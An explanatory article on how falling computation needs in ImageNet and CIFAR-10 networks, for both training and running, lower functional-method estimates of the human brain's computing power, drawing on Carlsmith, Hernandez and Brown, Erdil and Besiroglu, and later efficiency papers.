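# How algorithmic progress lowers estimates of the brain's computing power

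## How is the brain's computing power estimated from what machines can do?

An estimate of the brain's computing power is an estimate of how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do everything a human brain can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec published one in 1988, and others have followed, mostly from people who want to know when computers will be fast enough to match humans at mental work. Nobody can measure this number directly in the brain, because the brain does not do arithmetic the way a computer does, and neuroscientists do not know how it does most of what it does.

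One indirect way to estimate the brain's computing power is to take a computer program that already does the work of some part of the brain, count the program's operations, and scale that number up to the whole brain. Vision is a natural place to try this because programs have become good at naming the objects in photographs, and a large, well-studied region of the brain handles sight.

### Operations, networks and training

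These counts use the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s, the number of FLOP done per second, measures speed. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives two machines of that year for scale. A V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000, could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (a 1 followed by fourteen zeros). Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

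Most of the work in a neural network consists of repeating one step, called a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. This step contains two FLOP, but many papers count it as one FLOP, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two just because of how they count.

FLOP/s also doesn't measure how well a computer can store numbers or move them to where the arithmetic happens, and Carlsmith notes that memory or communication is often the bottleneck. His estimates assume that both are plentiful. They also assume that enough FLOP would get the brain's tasks done, but not that neurons perform anything like a FLOP.

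An image network takes in a photograph as numbers. A typical input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. These go through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds up the products, and the sums become the next layer's input. The last layer produces one score for each category on a fixed list ("cowboy boot", "killer whale"), and the category with the highest score is the network's answer.

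Training sets the network's weights. A program runs the network on a labeled photograph, compares the scores with the correct label, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next photographs. One pass through the whole collection is an epoch. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculate training compute by multiplying the FLOP per training image, the number of images in an epoch, and the number of epochs. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a new photograph needs only one pass through the layers. Many papers call the FLOP in that pass inference compute.

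Training a network takes far more computation than running it. For ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers, Carlsmith gives about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image and about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A common training run makes 90 passes through 1.28 million images, or about 115 million image presentations. Each presentation takes about three times as much computation as classifying an image, because the program must also calculate how to change the weights. By this rough estimate, training takes about 350 million times as much computation as classifying one image. This is within a factor of three of Carlsmith's ratio, and he rounds to powers of ten.

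The computation needed to run a program, rather than to train it, is the right comparison for a brain at work, because an adult recognising a cup is not learning what cups are at that moment. Carlsmith likewise asks about performing tasks rather than learning them. He warns that a computer fast enough to run a program with the brain's abilities might still be far too slow to train one.

### ImageNet

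Researchers need a fixed task to show that a newer network does the same job with less computation. In vision, that task has usually been labelling photographs from ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million images that people have sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010, ImageNet's makers ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 categories. According to the organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the contest set from 2012 on had 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers kept the test labels secret. PASCAL VOC, the best-known earlier contest, had 20 categories, with a single one for dogs, while ImageNet has 120 dog breeds.

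Each photograph in the set carries a single label, even when it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a network that answers "apple" is not really wrong. The organisers therefore let an entry name five categories per photograph and marked it correct if the label was among them. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of photographs a network gets right under this rule. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage for which its single best guess matches the label. Papers often give the error instead, which is 100 minus the accuracy. The two measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the contest used only top-5.

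*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits the ImageNet contest with making a big collection of labelled pictures the standard test. Every group trained on the same data and faced the same hidden test, so designs could be compared directly. The winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and fell to 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. The success of AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights, turned most of the field to neural networks within a year. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the classification contest came to an end. ImageNet is still useful for measuring progress in efficiency because the photographs and the scoring rule remained available, so anyone can train a new network on the same pictures and compare it with one from 2012. Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet's score as their fixed mark because it gave them a long trend to follow. They trained their own copy and held later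 networks to its top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, which is lower than the 83.6% implied by the contest result.

ImageNet is also the source of the common claim that networks recognise objects as well as people do, but the evidence on human performance is thin. Russakovsky and colleagues report results for two people who practised and then took the test. The first practised on 500 images and made 5.1% top-5 errors on 1,500 test images. The second practised on 100 and made 12.0% errors on 258. The "human level" of about 5% is therefore the score of one well-practised person. A network can match that score without seeing as a person does, because people and networks tend to make different kinds of errors. About 37% of the first person's errors came from fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and another 24% from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet, the network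 that won in 2014, more often failed on small or thin objects (21% of its errors) and on filtered photographs (13%). The first person made no errors because an object was small or thin.

### The functional method

Carlsmith talked to more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the brain's computing power in FLOP/s. The mechanistic method counts the operations needed to model neurons and synapses closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work artificial systems can already approximate and scales up the computing power those systems use to the whole brain. The limit method caps the number of operations using the brain's energy supply of about 20 watts and the minimum energy physics requires to erase a bit of information. The communication method uses the amount of information the brain can move as a clue to how much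 it can compute.

He takes the mechanistic method most seriously, and finds its range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it unlikely that the brain's tasks require more than the limit method allows (at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s), though he does not consider the argument conclusive. He has not vetted the communication estimates and gives them little weight. Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He gives the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one, for reasons that are easier to follow after seeing the calculation.

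A simple case comes from speech. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Eric Drexler, a technology researcher, made in 2019 from Deep Speech 2, a program that transcribes speech about as accurately as people do. The program needs around 10⁹ FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker. Drexler supposed that the same task occupies more than a thousandth of the brain. Multiplying by a thousand gives 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole. With images in place of speech, and with the assumptions written out one by one, the formula is:

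> whole-brain estimate = running cost × images per second × allowance for the machine's shortfall ÷ task share × scale-up factor

The running cost and the images per second multiply to give FLOP/s. The other terms are pure numbers.

| Term | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running cost | FLOP the network needs for one image | The software: one can count it |
| Images per second | How many images a person can recognise in a second | The brain: experiments on people |
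| Allowance for shortfall | How many times more FLOP a network would need to do the task fully as well as a person | Judgement |
| Task share | Fraction of the brain region's work that the task represents | Judgement |
| Scale-up factor | Size of the whole brain relative to the region | The brain: anatomy, once someone has chosen what to measure |

Even the terms in the formula that describe the brain involve some choice. Carlsmith uses a rate of ten images per second, and reports a fair amount of agreement on it among vision scientists. The people who took the ImageNet test averaged about one image a minute, which would make the estimate 600 times smaller. Ten per second seems the better figure, because the test asked people to identify details such as a dog's breed, which is a different task from recognizing a dog.

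The factor for scaling an estimate from part of the brain to the whole depends on the measure used. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but makes up about 82% of its mass. Scaling an estimate for the cortex to the whole brain therefore means multiplying it by more than 5 if we use neuron count, but by about 1.2 if we use mass. Nobody knows which measure, if either, reflects how much computation a brain region does.

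The two judgements are even less certain. The allowance for shortfall has to cover everything that people do better than the network at the same task, such as coping with odd photographs or telling apart far more than 1,000 kinds of thing. The task share is the fraction of a region's activity that goes into something like naming objects, which is hard to judge because the region does much else. In mice, the neurons of the primary visual cortex that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith doubts that this fraction can always be sensibly defined, and compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He calls his own values for both terms "very made-up".

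His three reasons for giving the functional method less weight each concern one of these uncertain terms. The allowance for shortfall is uncertain because he does not know how many FLOP/s it would take to replicate the function in full. The task share is uncertain in estimates that start from the visual cortex because he does not know what the region is doing. The scale-up factor is uncertain in estimates that start from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because he worries that the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He still takes the visual-cortex version as weak evidence that the mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is not much too low.

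The computation needed to run a given network is the only term in the estimate that comes from measuring the machine, and anyone who has the network can count it. None of the complaints above is about this term, which is also the one that algorithmic progress lowers. Algorithmic progress here means any improvement in a network's design, training or other software that reduces the computation needed for a fixed score.

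Suppose a new network matches an older one's ImageNet score with a tenth of the FLOP per image. The estimate for the whole brain then also drops to a tenth, as long as the other inputs stay the same. People still recognise about ten images a second, and the visual cortex has as many neurons as before. The new network must also fall short of human vision by the same margin as the old one, which equal ImageNet scores make plausible but don't guarantee.

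Savings of this size do happen. Hernandez and Brown found that training a network to match AlexNet's score took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The formula uses the computation needed to run a network, not to train it, so that must be measured separately. If it also falls, repeating the calculation every few years will give lower and lower estimates of the brain's computing power, even though the brain has not changed.

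## How much less computation does it take to train a network to a fixed vision score?

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train a network to a fixed vision score fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, would have cut the cost of the same training about 11-fold. A later statistical study of published networks estimated a halving time closer to nine months, with a wide margin of error.

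### Counting the cost of a training run

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, write the cost of training as:

> training compute = 3 × FLOP per forward pass × images in the training set × epochs

A forward pass is the single pass through the network that classifies a photograph. The 3 also covers the backward pass, in which the computer works from the last layer to the first to find out how to change the weights. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and on the layer's inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass through that layer.

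For most of their networks, Hernandez and Brown used the example code from PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and kept its recommended settings with few changes. Each run lasted 90 epochs. They counted the FLOP per image with a software tool and checked its counts against other methods for several networks. They trained fifteen networks this way, including AlexNet, and recorded how many epochs each one took to reach AlexNet's final score of 79.1%. Their copies mostly scored a little below the originals. GoogLeNet, for example, ended at 88.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 89.9% in its original paper.

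AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations per image and took all 90 epochs, so its training compute is 3 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 90, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁷. EfficientNet-b0, which Google researchers published in 2019, needs 0.39 billion operations per image and took 4 epochs, which gives 6 × 10¹⁵. The table shows every network that set a record for the lowest training compute.

| Network | Published | Epochs to reach 79.1% | Operations per image (billions) | Training compute (10¹⁵) | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving per epoch | Total saving |
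| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

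Hernandez and Brown label their totals "teraflop/s-days", a unit equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, but the totals only make sense in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP. OpenAI, their employer, announced the result on a web page that lists AlexNet at 3.1 teraflop/s-days, which agrees with the 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP above. Erdil and Besiroglu use a higher figure for AlexNet, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Much of the difference probably arises because Hernandez and Brown's counting tool seems to count a multiply-accumulate as one operation rather than two. This doesn't affect the 44-fold reduction, because the same factor of two applies to both networks.

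The 44-fold fall describes the network that needed the least training computation at each date, and those networks are not typical. VGG-11, from 2014, took only 12 epochs to match AlexNet but needed ten times as many operations per image, so training it to that score took 38% more computation. A wide version of ResNet-50 from 2016 also took more computation than AlexNet, while ResNet-50 itself took a little under half as much as AlexNet. Most designers were trying to raise the final score, and many of them used more computation to do it.

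### Fewer epochs or cheaper epochs

Training takes less computation if a network needs fewer passes through the photographs, called epochs, or if each epoch takes less computation. EfficientNet-b0 reduced the number of epochs by a factor of 22 and the computation per epoch by a factor of 2.0, for a total reduction of 44 times. The two ShuffleNets saved mostly on computation per epoch. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but still needed less computation overall, because it reached AlexNet's score in 8 epochs, while AlexNet took 90.

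The functional method uses only the computation needed to run a network, so this split matters more than the total for estimating the brain's computing power. Replacing AlexNet with GoogLeNet in 2014 would have raised the estimate 2.6-fold, even though GoogLeNet took less than a quarter as much computation to train. Replacing AlexNet with EfficientNet-b0, which took 44 times less computation to train, would have only halved the estimate.

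That comparison uses each network at its published size, and most of them can score well above 79.1% when fully trained. A smaller network that needs its full training to reach AlexNet's score would take less computation to run. Hernandez and Brown looked only briefly at the computation needed to run networks, and report an 18-fold fall in five years.

### What made training cheaper

Hernandez and Brown attribute the reduction in training computation to batch normalization, residual connections, sparser connections between layers, automated search for good designs, and choosing a network of the right size. These attributions are in part informed guesses, because they did not remove the features one at a time to measure what each contributed. They also warn that the gains may not simply multiply.

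Batch normalization addresses a problem caused by all the layers changing at once during training. When the weights of an early layer shift, the numbers it passes on may become much larger or smaller, and the later layers have to adjust to the new range before they can learn anything else. Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside the network so that they have a steady average and spread across the group of photographs being processed. The network can then take larger training steps without training becoming unstable. The recommended starting step size is 0.01 for GoogLeNet and VGG, which predate batch normalization, and 0.1 for the later networks. Hernandez and Brown cite a 14-fold reduction from batch normalization in the computation needed to train the Inception network to its original accuracy. They also tried training a ShuffleNet without it, and the network did not learn at all,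 though they suspect that more careful starting weights would have helped.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction to its input, not a whole new description of the image. The addition also helps during the backward pass, because the error signal can travel through it to the early layers without shrinking at every step. Both ShuffleNets and EfficientNet-b0 have residual connections.

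Sparse designs connect each unit to only some of the units before it, which leaves out many of the multiplications in a layer. Hernandez and Brown think sparsity accounts for at least the factor of 4.3 that GoogLeNet gained over AlexNet. If so, batch normalization and residual connections together would account for the remaining factor of 5.8 in ShuffleNet v2's total of 25.

A network built for a high score is larger than it needs to be for a modest one, which wastes computation. Shrinking ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet's score cut the computation needed to train it to that level by a factor of 2.1. The last reduction, a factor of 1.8 from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet-b0, came from a design that a computer program found by trying many alternatives.

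The schedule for the step size (the learning rate) also had a large effect. In the common recipe, training uses large steps for 30 epochs and then cuts the step size by a factor of ten. Large steps improve the network quickly at first but then keep overshooting better settings, so accuracy jumps after the cut. Many of the newer networks therefore reached AlexNet's score in epoch 31, right after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a gradual decline for every network except AlexNet, and the networks reached the score earlier with almost no change in final accuracy.

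### How far to trust the 44

The smoother schedule often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four. Better schedules improve training, so it is fair to count them. But the table uses the dates of the original networks, and Hernandez and Brown chose the smooth schedule when they retrained them. If GoogLeNet had reached the score in epoch 31 rather than epoch 8, its saving over AlexNet would have been 1.1-fold instead of 4.3-fold. Some of the progress that the table assigns to 2014 may therefore have come later.

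The amount of computation AlexNet needed is also open to question, because its score rose very slowly towards the end of training. After 62 of its 90 epochs it had already reached 78.8%, 0.3 points short of its final score. If its designers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold fall in the computation required. That would change the pace very little, since a 30-fold fall over seven years means a halving time of about 17 months.

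Hernandez and Brown did not train EfficientNet-b0 themselves. They got the figure of 4 epochs from its designers, one of whom ran an extra experiment with a shorter warm-up period. Of the networks they did train, ShuffleNet v2 needed the least computation, with a 25-fold saving by June 2018. That saving also gives a halving time of about 16 months, so the trend does not depend on EfficientNet-b0. The total leaves out the computation used in the automated search that produced EfficientNet-b0, because Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run.

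Other choices probably make the factor of 44 too low. Only AlexNet was tuned for AlexNet's score. The designers of the later networks aimed for higher scores, so tuning those networks for early learning could only reduce the computation they needed to match AlexNet. The largest omission is progress before 2012. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's score, so nobody can measure how much computation an earlier method would have needed to do so. Hernandez and Brown think it would have needed a very large amount, so 44 may strongly underestimate the progress in image classification. They give the example of Go, where scaling up a 2013 program to the level of AlphaGo, which beat top professionals, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo used.

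They also checked a harder score, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger relative of EfficientNet-b0, reached it in 71 epochs, and they report a 10-fold saving and a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months at AlexNet's level. However, OpenAI's table lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of 23, but states a reduction of 10. The smaller number may be missing the factor of 3 for training, in which case the ratio would be about 8. The saving was substantial either way, but the close match between the halving times deserves little weight.

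### An estimate from published networks

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results instead of retraining networks. They gathered the ImageNet accuracy of computer vision models, starting from an existing collection of 124, along with each model's year, number of training images, and estimated training compute. They then fitted an equation that predicts top-1 accuracy from the other three variables. They excluded re-implementations of older networks, because they found the reported scores unreliable, and networks from automated design searches, including the one that holds the record in Hernandez and Brown's table.

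With their fitted values put in, and the random error left out, the equation is:

> accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)
>
> C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)
>
> D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, ln is the natural logarithm, and compute and images are multiples of what AlexNet used. C measures how high an accuracy the computation allows, and D does the same for data. Because the equation multiplies C and D, a shortage of either computation or data limits accuracy.

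For AlexNet, the year term and both logarithms are zero, so the equation gives an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%. The paper gives AlexNet's top-1 accuracy as 36.7% in one place and about 63% in another. The 36.7% is almost certainly the error rate, because the two numbers add up to nearly 100% and the equation's result is close to 63%.

The halving time comes from comparing the two ways to increase C. One year of better algorithms adds 0.159 to C. Adding as much without better algorithms would take about 2.8 times the training compute. Better algorithms therefore cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.8 per year, which is a halving time of about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the equation on many random resamplings of their data. The average halving time over these fits was 8.95 months, which they report as nine.

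The resampling also gives a wide 95% interval for the halving time, from about 4 months to 25. Over seven years, a halving time of nine months would cut the computation needed roughly 650-fold, compared with 10-fold at 25 months and two million-fold at 4 months. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months falls well inside the interval, and Epoch AI, the research group that published a summary of the study, describes the two results as consistent. Erdil and Besiroglu had too few networks from the early years to estimate each year separately, so their equation assumes a constant pace and cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

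They used the same equation to divide the credit for rising accuracy among algorithms, computation and data. A later network usually has better algorithms and more computation, and sometimes more data, but the credit each gets depends on the order in which the changes enter the equation. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the credit over every possible order. Algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and computation for 35%; both networks trained on the same number of images. From ResNeXt-101, a descendant of ResNet-50, to BiT-L, a much larger network trained on more images, algorithms account for 25%, computation for 50% and data for 25%. Over all the comparisons, Epoch AI summarizes the shares as roughly 45% for algorithms, 45% for computation and 10% for data.

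These shares explain gains in accuracy, not savings in computation at a fixed score. But they show why a fixed score is necessary, because about half of the rise in ImageNet accuracy came from using more computation. The newest and most accurate network is therefore a poor guide to how little computation the task takes. According to the equation, most of the algorithmic gains came from better use of computation, and under a quarter from better use of data.

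### Easy scores and hard scores

Erdil and Besiroglu object that the size of a measured saving depends on the score chosen. If the score is easy, old networks can reach it with a little more computation, and new ones have little room to improve on them. If the score is very hard, an old network might need an enormous amount of computation to reach it, or might never get there, and any new network that does will look like a huge advance. They used their equation to calculate the halving time at five scores:

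| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

From this they conclude that the estimate could vary about tenfold with the choice of score. But nearly all of the variation comes from the last row. Between 60% and 80%, the halving time shortens by only a month. The figure for 88%, a halving every 20 days, results from the form of the equation. With ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs and the algorithms of 2012, the data term is 0.86, so no amount of computation could raise accuracy above 86%. Close to such a ceiling, the required computation rises steeply. Better algorithms that raise the ceiling slightly therefore reduce the required computation sharply, and the equation gives a very short halving time. Erdil and Besiroglu caution against using the equation far outside the range of their data.

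The general point still holds, and it also applies to language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that their measured progress depends strongly on the amount of computation and on the reference point. But the point doesn't explain the gap between nine months and 16. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because AlexNet's score is easy to reach. Yet at 60%, close to AlexNet's level, their own table gives 7.7 months, less than half of 16.

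Their other suggestion is that old networks benefit from faster software libraries when retrained today, which would hide part of the progress. This also seems weak, since a faster library shortens the time a calculation takes but doesn't generally reduce the number of operations, which is what Hernandez and Brown counted. The most likely explanation is that nine months is a very uncertain estimate. The direct measurement of 16 months is the better guide to how fast the computation needed to reach AlexNet's score fell.

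### Measurements since 2019

OpenAI set up a public list of efficiency records in 2020 and invited other researchers to add to it. A June 2025 copy of the list, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, has no vision entry later than EfficientNet-b0 in May 2019. This gap reflects how few people submitted results more than what newer networks can do. Economists still rely on the older work. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines several estimates of algorithmic progress and uses Erdil and Besiroglu's nine months for computer vision.

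More recent experiments have looked only at how much a better training method saves when the network stays the same. The largest is AlgoPerf, a competition in which teams may change the training algorithm but not the network, the data or the hardware. The organisers measure how long each entry takes to reach a fixed score. For ImageNet, MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* page lists target error rates of 22.6% for ResNet-50 and 22.7% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another. Both equal about 77% top-1 accuracy.

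*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first round. The winning entry used Distributed Shampoo, which accounts for how the weights affect one another when adjusting them. The popular method Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately. On the vision transformer, Shampoo reached the target in 43% of the allowed time, about half the 91% taken by the organisers' baseline, a well-tuned relative of Adam. On ResNet-50, only one entry reached the target reliably, and it used 97% of the allowed time. Shampoo and the baseline each reached it in at least one attempt but narrowly missed it in others. Averaged over eight tasks, most of them unrelated to photographs, Shampoo was about 28% faster than the baseline.

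Another training method saves even less on ResNet-50. *NysAct* (2025) reports that its method reached 72% top-1 accuracy in 115 epochs, compared with 126 for the standard method. Results like these suggest that new training algorithms now save at most a factor of two on a fixed, well-studied network, and often much less. They can't show how much a new network design would save, and they measure time or epochs, which are only loosely related to FLOP.

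Savings in FLOP are easier to find for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. Enthusiasts compete to train a network to 94% accuracy on it as fast as possible with a single graphics processor. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reported a run that took 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and was 1.9 times faster than the previous record, from 2023. By mid-2026 the record had dropped to 1.98 seconds, according to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*.

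Jordan, in *cifar10-airbench*, lists 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to reach 94% accuracy with a later version of the code from the 3.29-second run, a fifth less than before. The FLOP needed for 96% fell by more than half, from 7.2 × 10¹⁵ to 3.1 × 10¹⁵. The reduction was larger for the harder score, as expected from Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, and the evidence here is a count of operations in actual training runs. Standard training of ResNet-18, a small relative of ResNet-50, takes 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach 96%, about ten times as much as Jordan's version.

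## How much less computation does it take to run a network at a fixed vision score?

Running a network that matches AlexNet's ImageNet score took about 65 times less computation in 2021 than in 2012. Matching ResNet-50's higher score took about 15 times less in 2024 than in 2015. The functional method depends on these figures. The 44-fold fall in training compute can't replace them, because most of that fall came from training for fewer epochs.

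### Two early comparisons

Alongside their study of training, Hernandez and Brown made two quick checks of how much computation networks need to run. The first used a comparison in *ShuffleNet* (2017), which introduced a family of networks for phones. AlexNet needs 720 million multiply-accumulates per image and gets 57.2% top-1 accuracy from a single view of each photograph. A ShuffleNet with half the usual number of channels needs 38 million and gets 58.4%. (A channel is one of the grids of numbers that a layer produces, each showing where in the picture some pattern appears.) Hernandez and Brown estimated that the computation needed fell 18-fold in five years, halving every 15 months.

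The ShuffleNet in their training study was the full-width version, which needs 140 million multiply-accumulates. It scores 67.6%, ten points above AlexNet, so it is larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet. Halving the channels cuts the computation to roughly a quarter, because a layer's computation grows with the number of input channels times the number of output channels.

The second check used ResNet-50. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) reports that ResNet-50 uses 4.1 billion multiply-accumulates for 76.0% top-1 accuracy, while EfficientNet-B0 uses 0.39 billion for 77.1%. Hernandez and Brown report this as a 10-fold saving in three and a half years, or a halving time of 13 months.

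They suggest that the computation needed to train networks and the computation needed to run them might fall at similar rates, but they warn that they have many fewer data points for running. Each of these halving times comes from just two networks, so neither shows whether the computation needed fell steadily.

### The record since 2019

Later papers extend both comparisons. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) presents networks that Google researchers designed for phones. In *MicroNet* (2021), Li, Chen and colleagues looked for the best accuracy possible with 4 to 21 million multiply-accumulates. In *GhostNetV3* (2024), Liu, Hao and colleagues kept an existing phone network and changed how they trained it.

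Most of these papers count multiply-accumulates, often calling them "FLOPs", so the table shows double their figures. GhostNetV3's figure is also doubled, assuming it follows the same convention, as is usual for networks small enough to run on phones.

| Fixed score | Year | Network | Top-1 accuracy | FLOP per image (millions) | Saving | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 2012 | AlexNet | 57.2% | 1,440 | 1 | *ShuffleNet* |
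| AlexNet | 2017 | ShuffleNet 0.5× | 58.4% | 76 | 19 | *ShuffleNet* |
| AlexNet | 2019 | MobileNetV3-Small 0.5× | 58.0% | 42 | 34 | Li and colleagues |
| AlexNet | 2021 | MicroNet-M2# | 58.2% | 22 | 65 | Li and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 8,200 | 1 | Tan and Le |
| ResNet-50 | 2019 | EfficientNet-B0 | 77.1% | 780 | 11 | Tan and Le |
| ResNet-50 | 2019 | MobileNetV3-Large | 75.2% | 438 | 19 | *Searching for MobileNetV3* |
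| ResNet-50 | 2024 | GhostNetV3 1.3× | 79.1% | 538 | 15 | Liu and colleagues |

MobileNetV3-Large scores 0.8 points below ResNet-50, so its 19-fold reduction in computation doesn't quite hold the score fixed. MicroNet-M2# reaches 80.1% top-5 accuracy, so it also passes the 79.1% mark that Hernandez and Brown used for AlexNet. A network that needs less computation may exist at either score, so each figure is an upper limit on the computation needed at its date.

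A 65-fold fall in nine years is six halvings, or one every 18 months on average. The required computation fell 19-fold in the first five years but only 3.5-fold in the next four, when it halved about every 27 months.

The slowdown is sharper at higher scores. GhostNetV3 is three points more accurate than ResNet-50, so the fairest comparison is with a network that matches its score. EfficientNet-B1, from 2019, also scores 79.1% but needs 0.70 billion multiply-accumulates to GhostNetV3's 0.269 billion. That is a 2.6-fold reduction in five years, or a halving every three and a half years. Two or three networks are weak evidence for a trend, but both series show a slowdown.

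The size of the reduction also depends on the starting network. VGG-16, from 2014, needs 15.3 billion multiply-accumulates for 71.5% accuracy. A slimmed-down MobileNetV3-Large from 2019 needs 0.155 billion for 73.3%, about 99 times fewer. This drop is much larger than the 19-fold fall at AlexNet's level over a similar period because VGG-16 was inefficient even for its time. GoogLeNet, also from 2014, came within three percentage points of VGG-16's accuracy with a tenth of the operations. An estimate of the brain's computing power based on VGG-16 would therefore have fallen substantially if someone had switched to a more efficient network of the same age.

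Since 2021, designers have paid more attention to running time than to operation counts, which makes the table hard to extend. The headline result of *MobileNetV4* (2024) is 87% accuracy in 3.8 milliseconds on the AI chip of a Pixel 8 phone. *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* (2026) lists EfficientFormer-L1, a small vision transformer, at 79.2% accuracy and 1.6 milliseconds on an iPhone 12. A widened MobileNetV2 takes the same time and scores 74.7%. Accuracy at a fixed speed has kept rising, but these results don't give a FLOP figure for the functional method.

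The computation savings reported in *DeepTraverse* (2025) can't go in the same table as the others. The paper reports a network that beats GhostNet, the forerunner of GhostNetV3, by 0.76 points with 28.6% fewer FLOP, and beats EfficientNet by 3.54 points. These margins put EfficientNet 2.8 points below GhostNet. If the EfficientNet were B0 with its published score of 77.1%, GhostNet would score about 80%, which is higher than its improved successor. The comparison must therefore use a weaker EfficientNet or different training.

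### Cheaper convolutions

Most of the computation in these networks goes into convolutions. A convolution slides a small window, called a kernel, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the numbers inside the window, in every input channel, by a set of weights, and adds up the products to get one number in one output channel. With a kernel k numbers wide, M input channels, N output channels and P positions, the cost in multiply-accumulates is:

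> standard convolution = k² × M × N × P

The largest single saving came from splitting this into two steps. The first step, a depthwise convolution, applies one k × k filter to each input channel separately and costs k² × M × P. The second, a pointwise convolution, mixes the channels at each position without looking at the neighbouring positions, and costs M × N × P. Together they make a depthwise separable convolution, and dividing their total cost by that of the standard convolution gives:

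> cost ratio = 1/N + 1/k²

With 256 output channels and a 3 × 3 kernel, the ratio is 1/256 + 1/9, or 0.115, so the separable version needs about 8.7 times fewer multiply-accumulates. In a layer that also has 256 input channels and covers a 14 × 14 grid of positions, the number falls from 115.6 million to 13.3 million.

The separable version is less flexible. A standard convolution can detect a different shape in each input channel for every output, while a separable one detects a single shape per input channel and reuses the result across outputs. Image networks seem to lose little accuracy as a result. MobileNetV1, which uses separable convolutions almost throughout, gets 70.6% accuracy with 569 million multiply-accumulates, according to the survey *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026). GoogLeNet uses 1.5 billion to get 68.7%.

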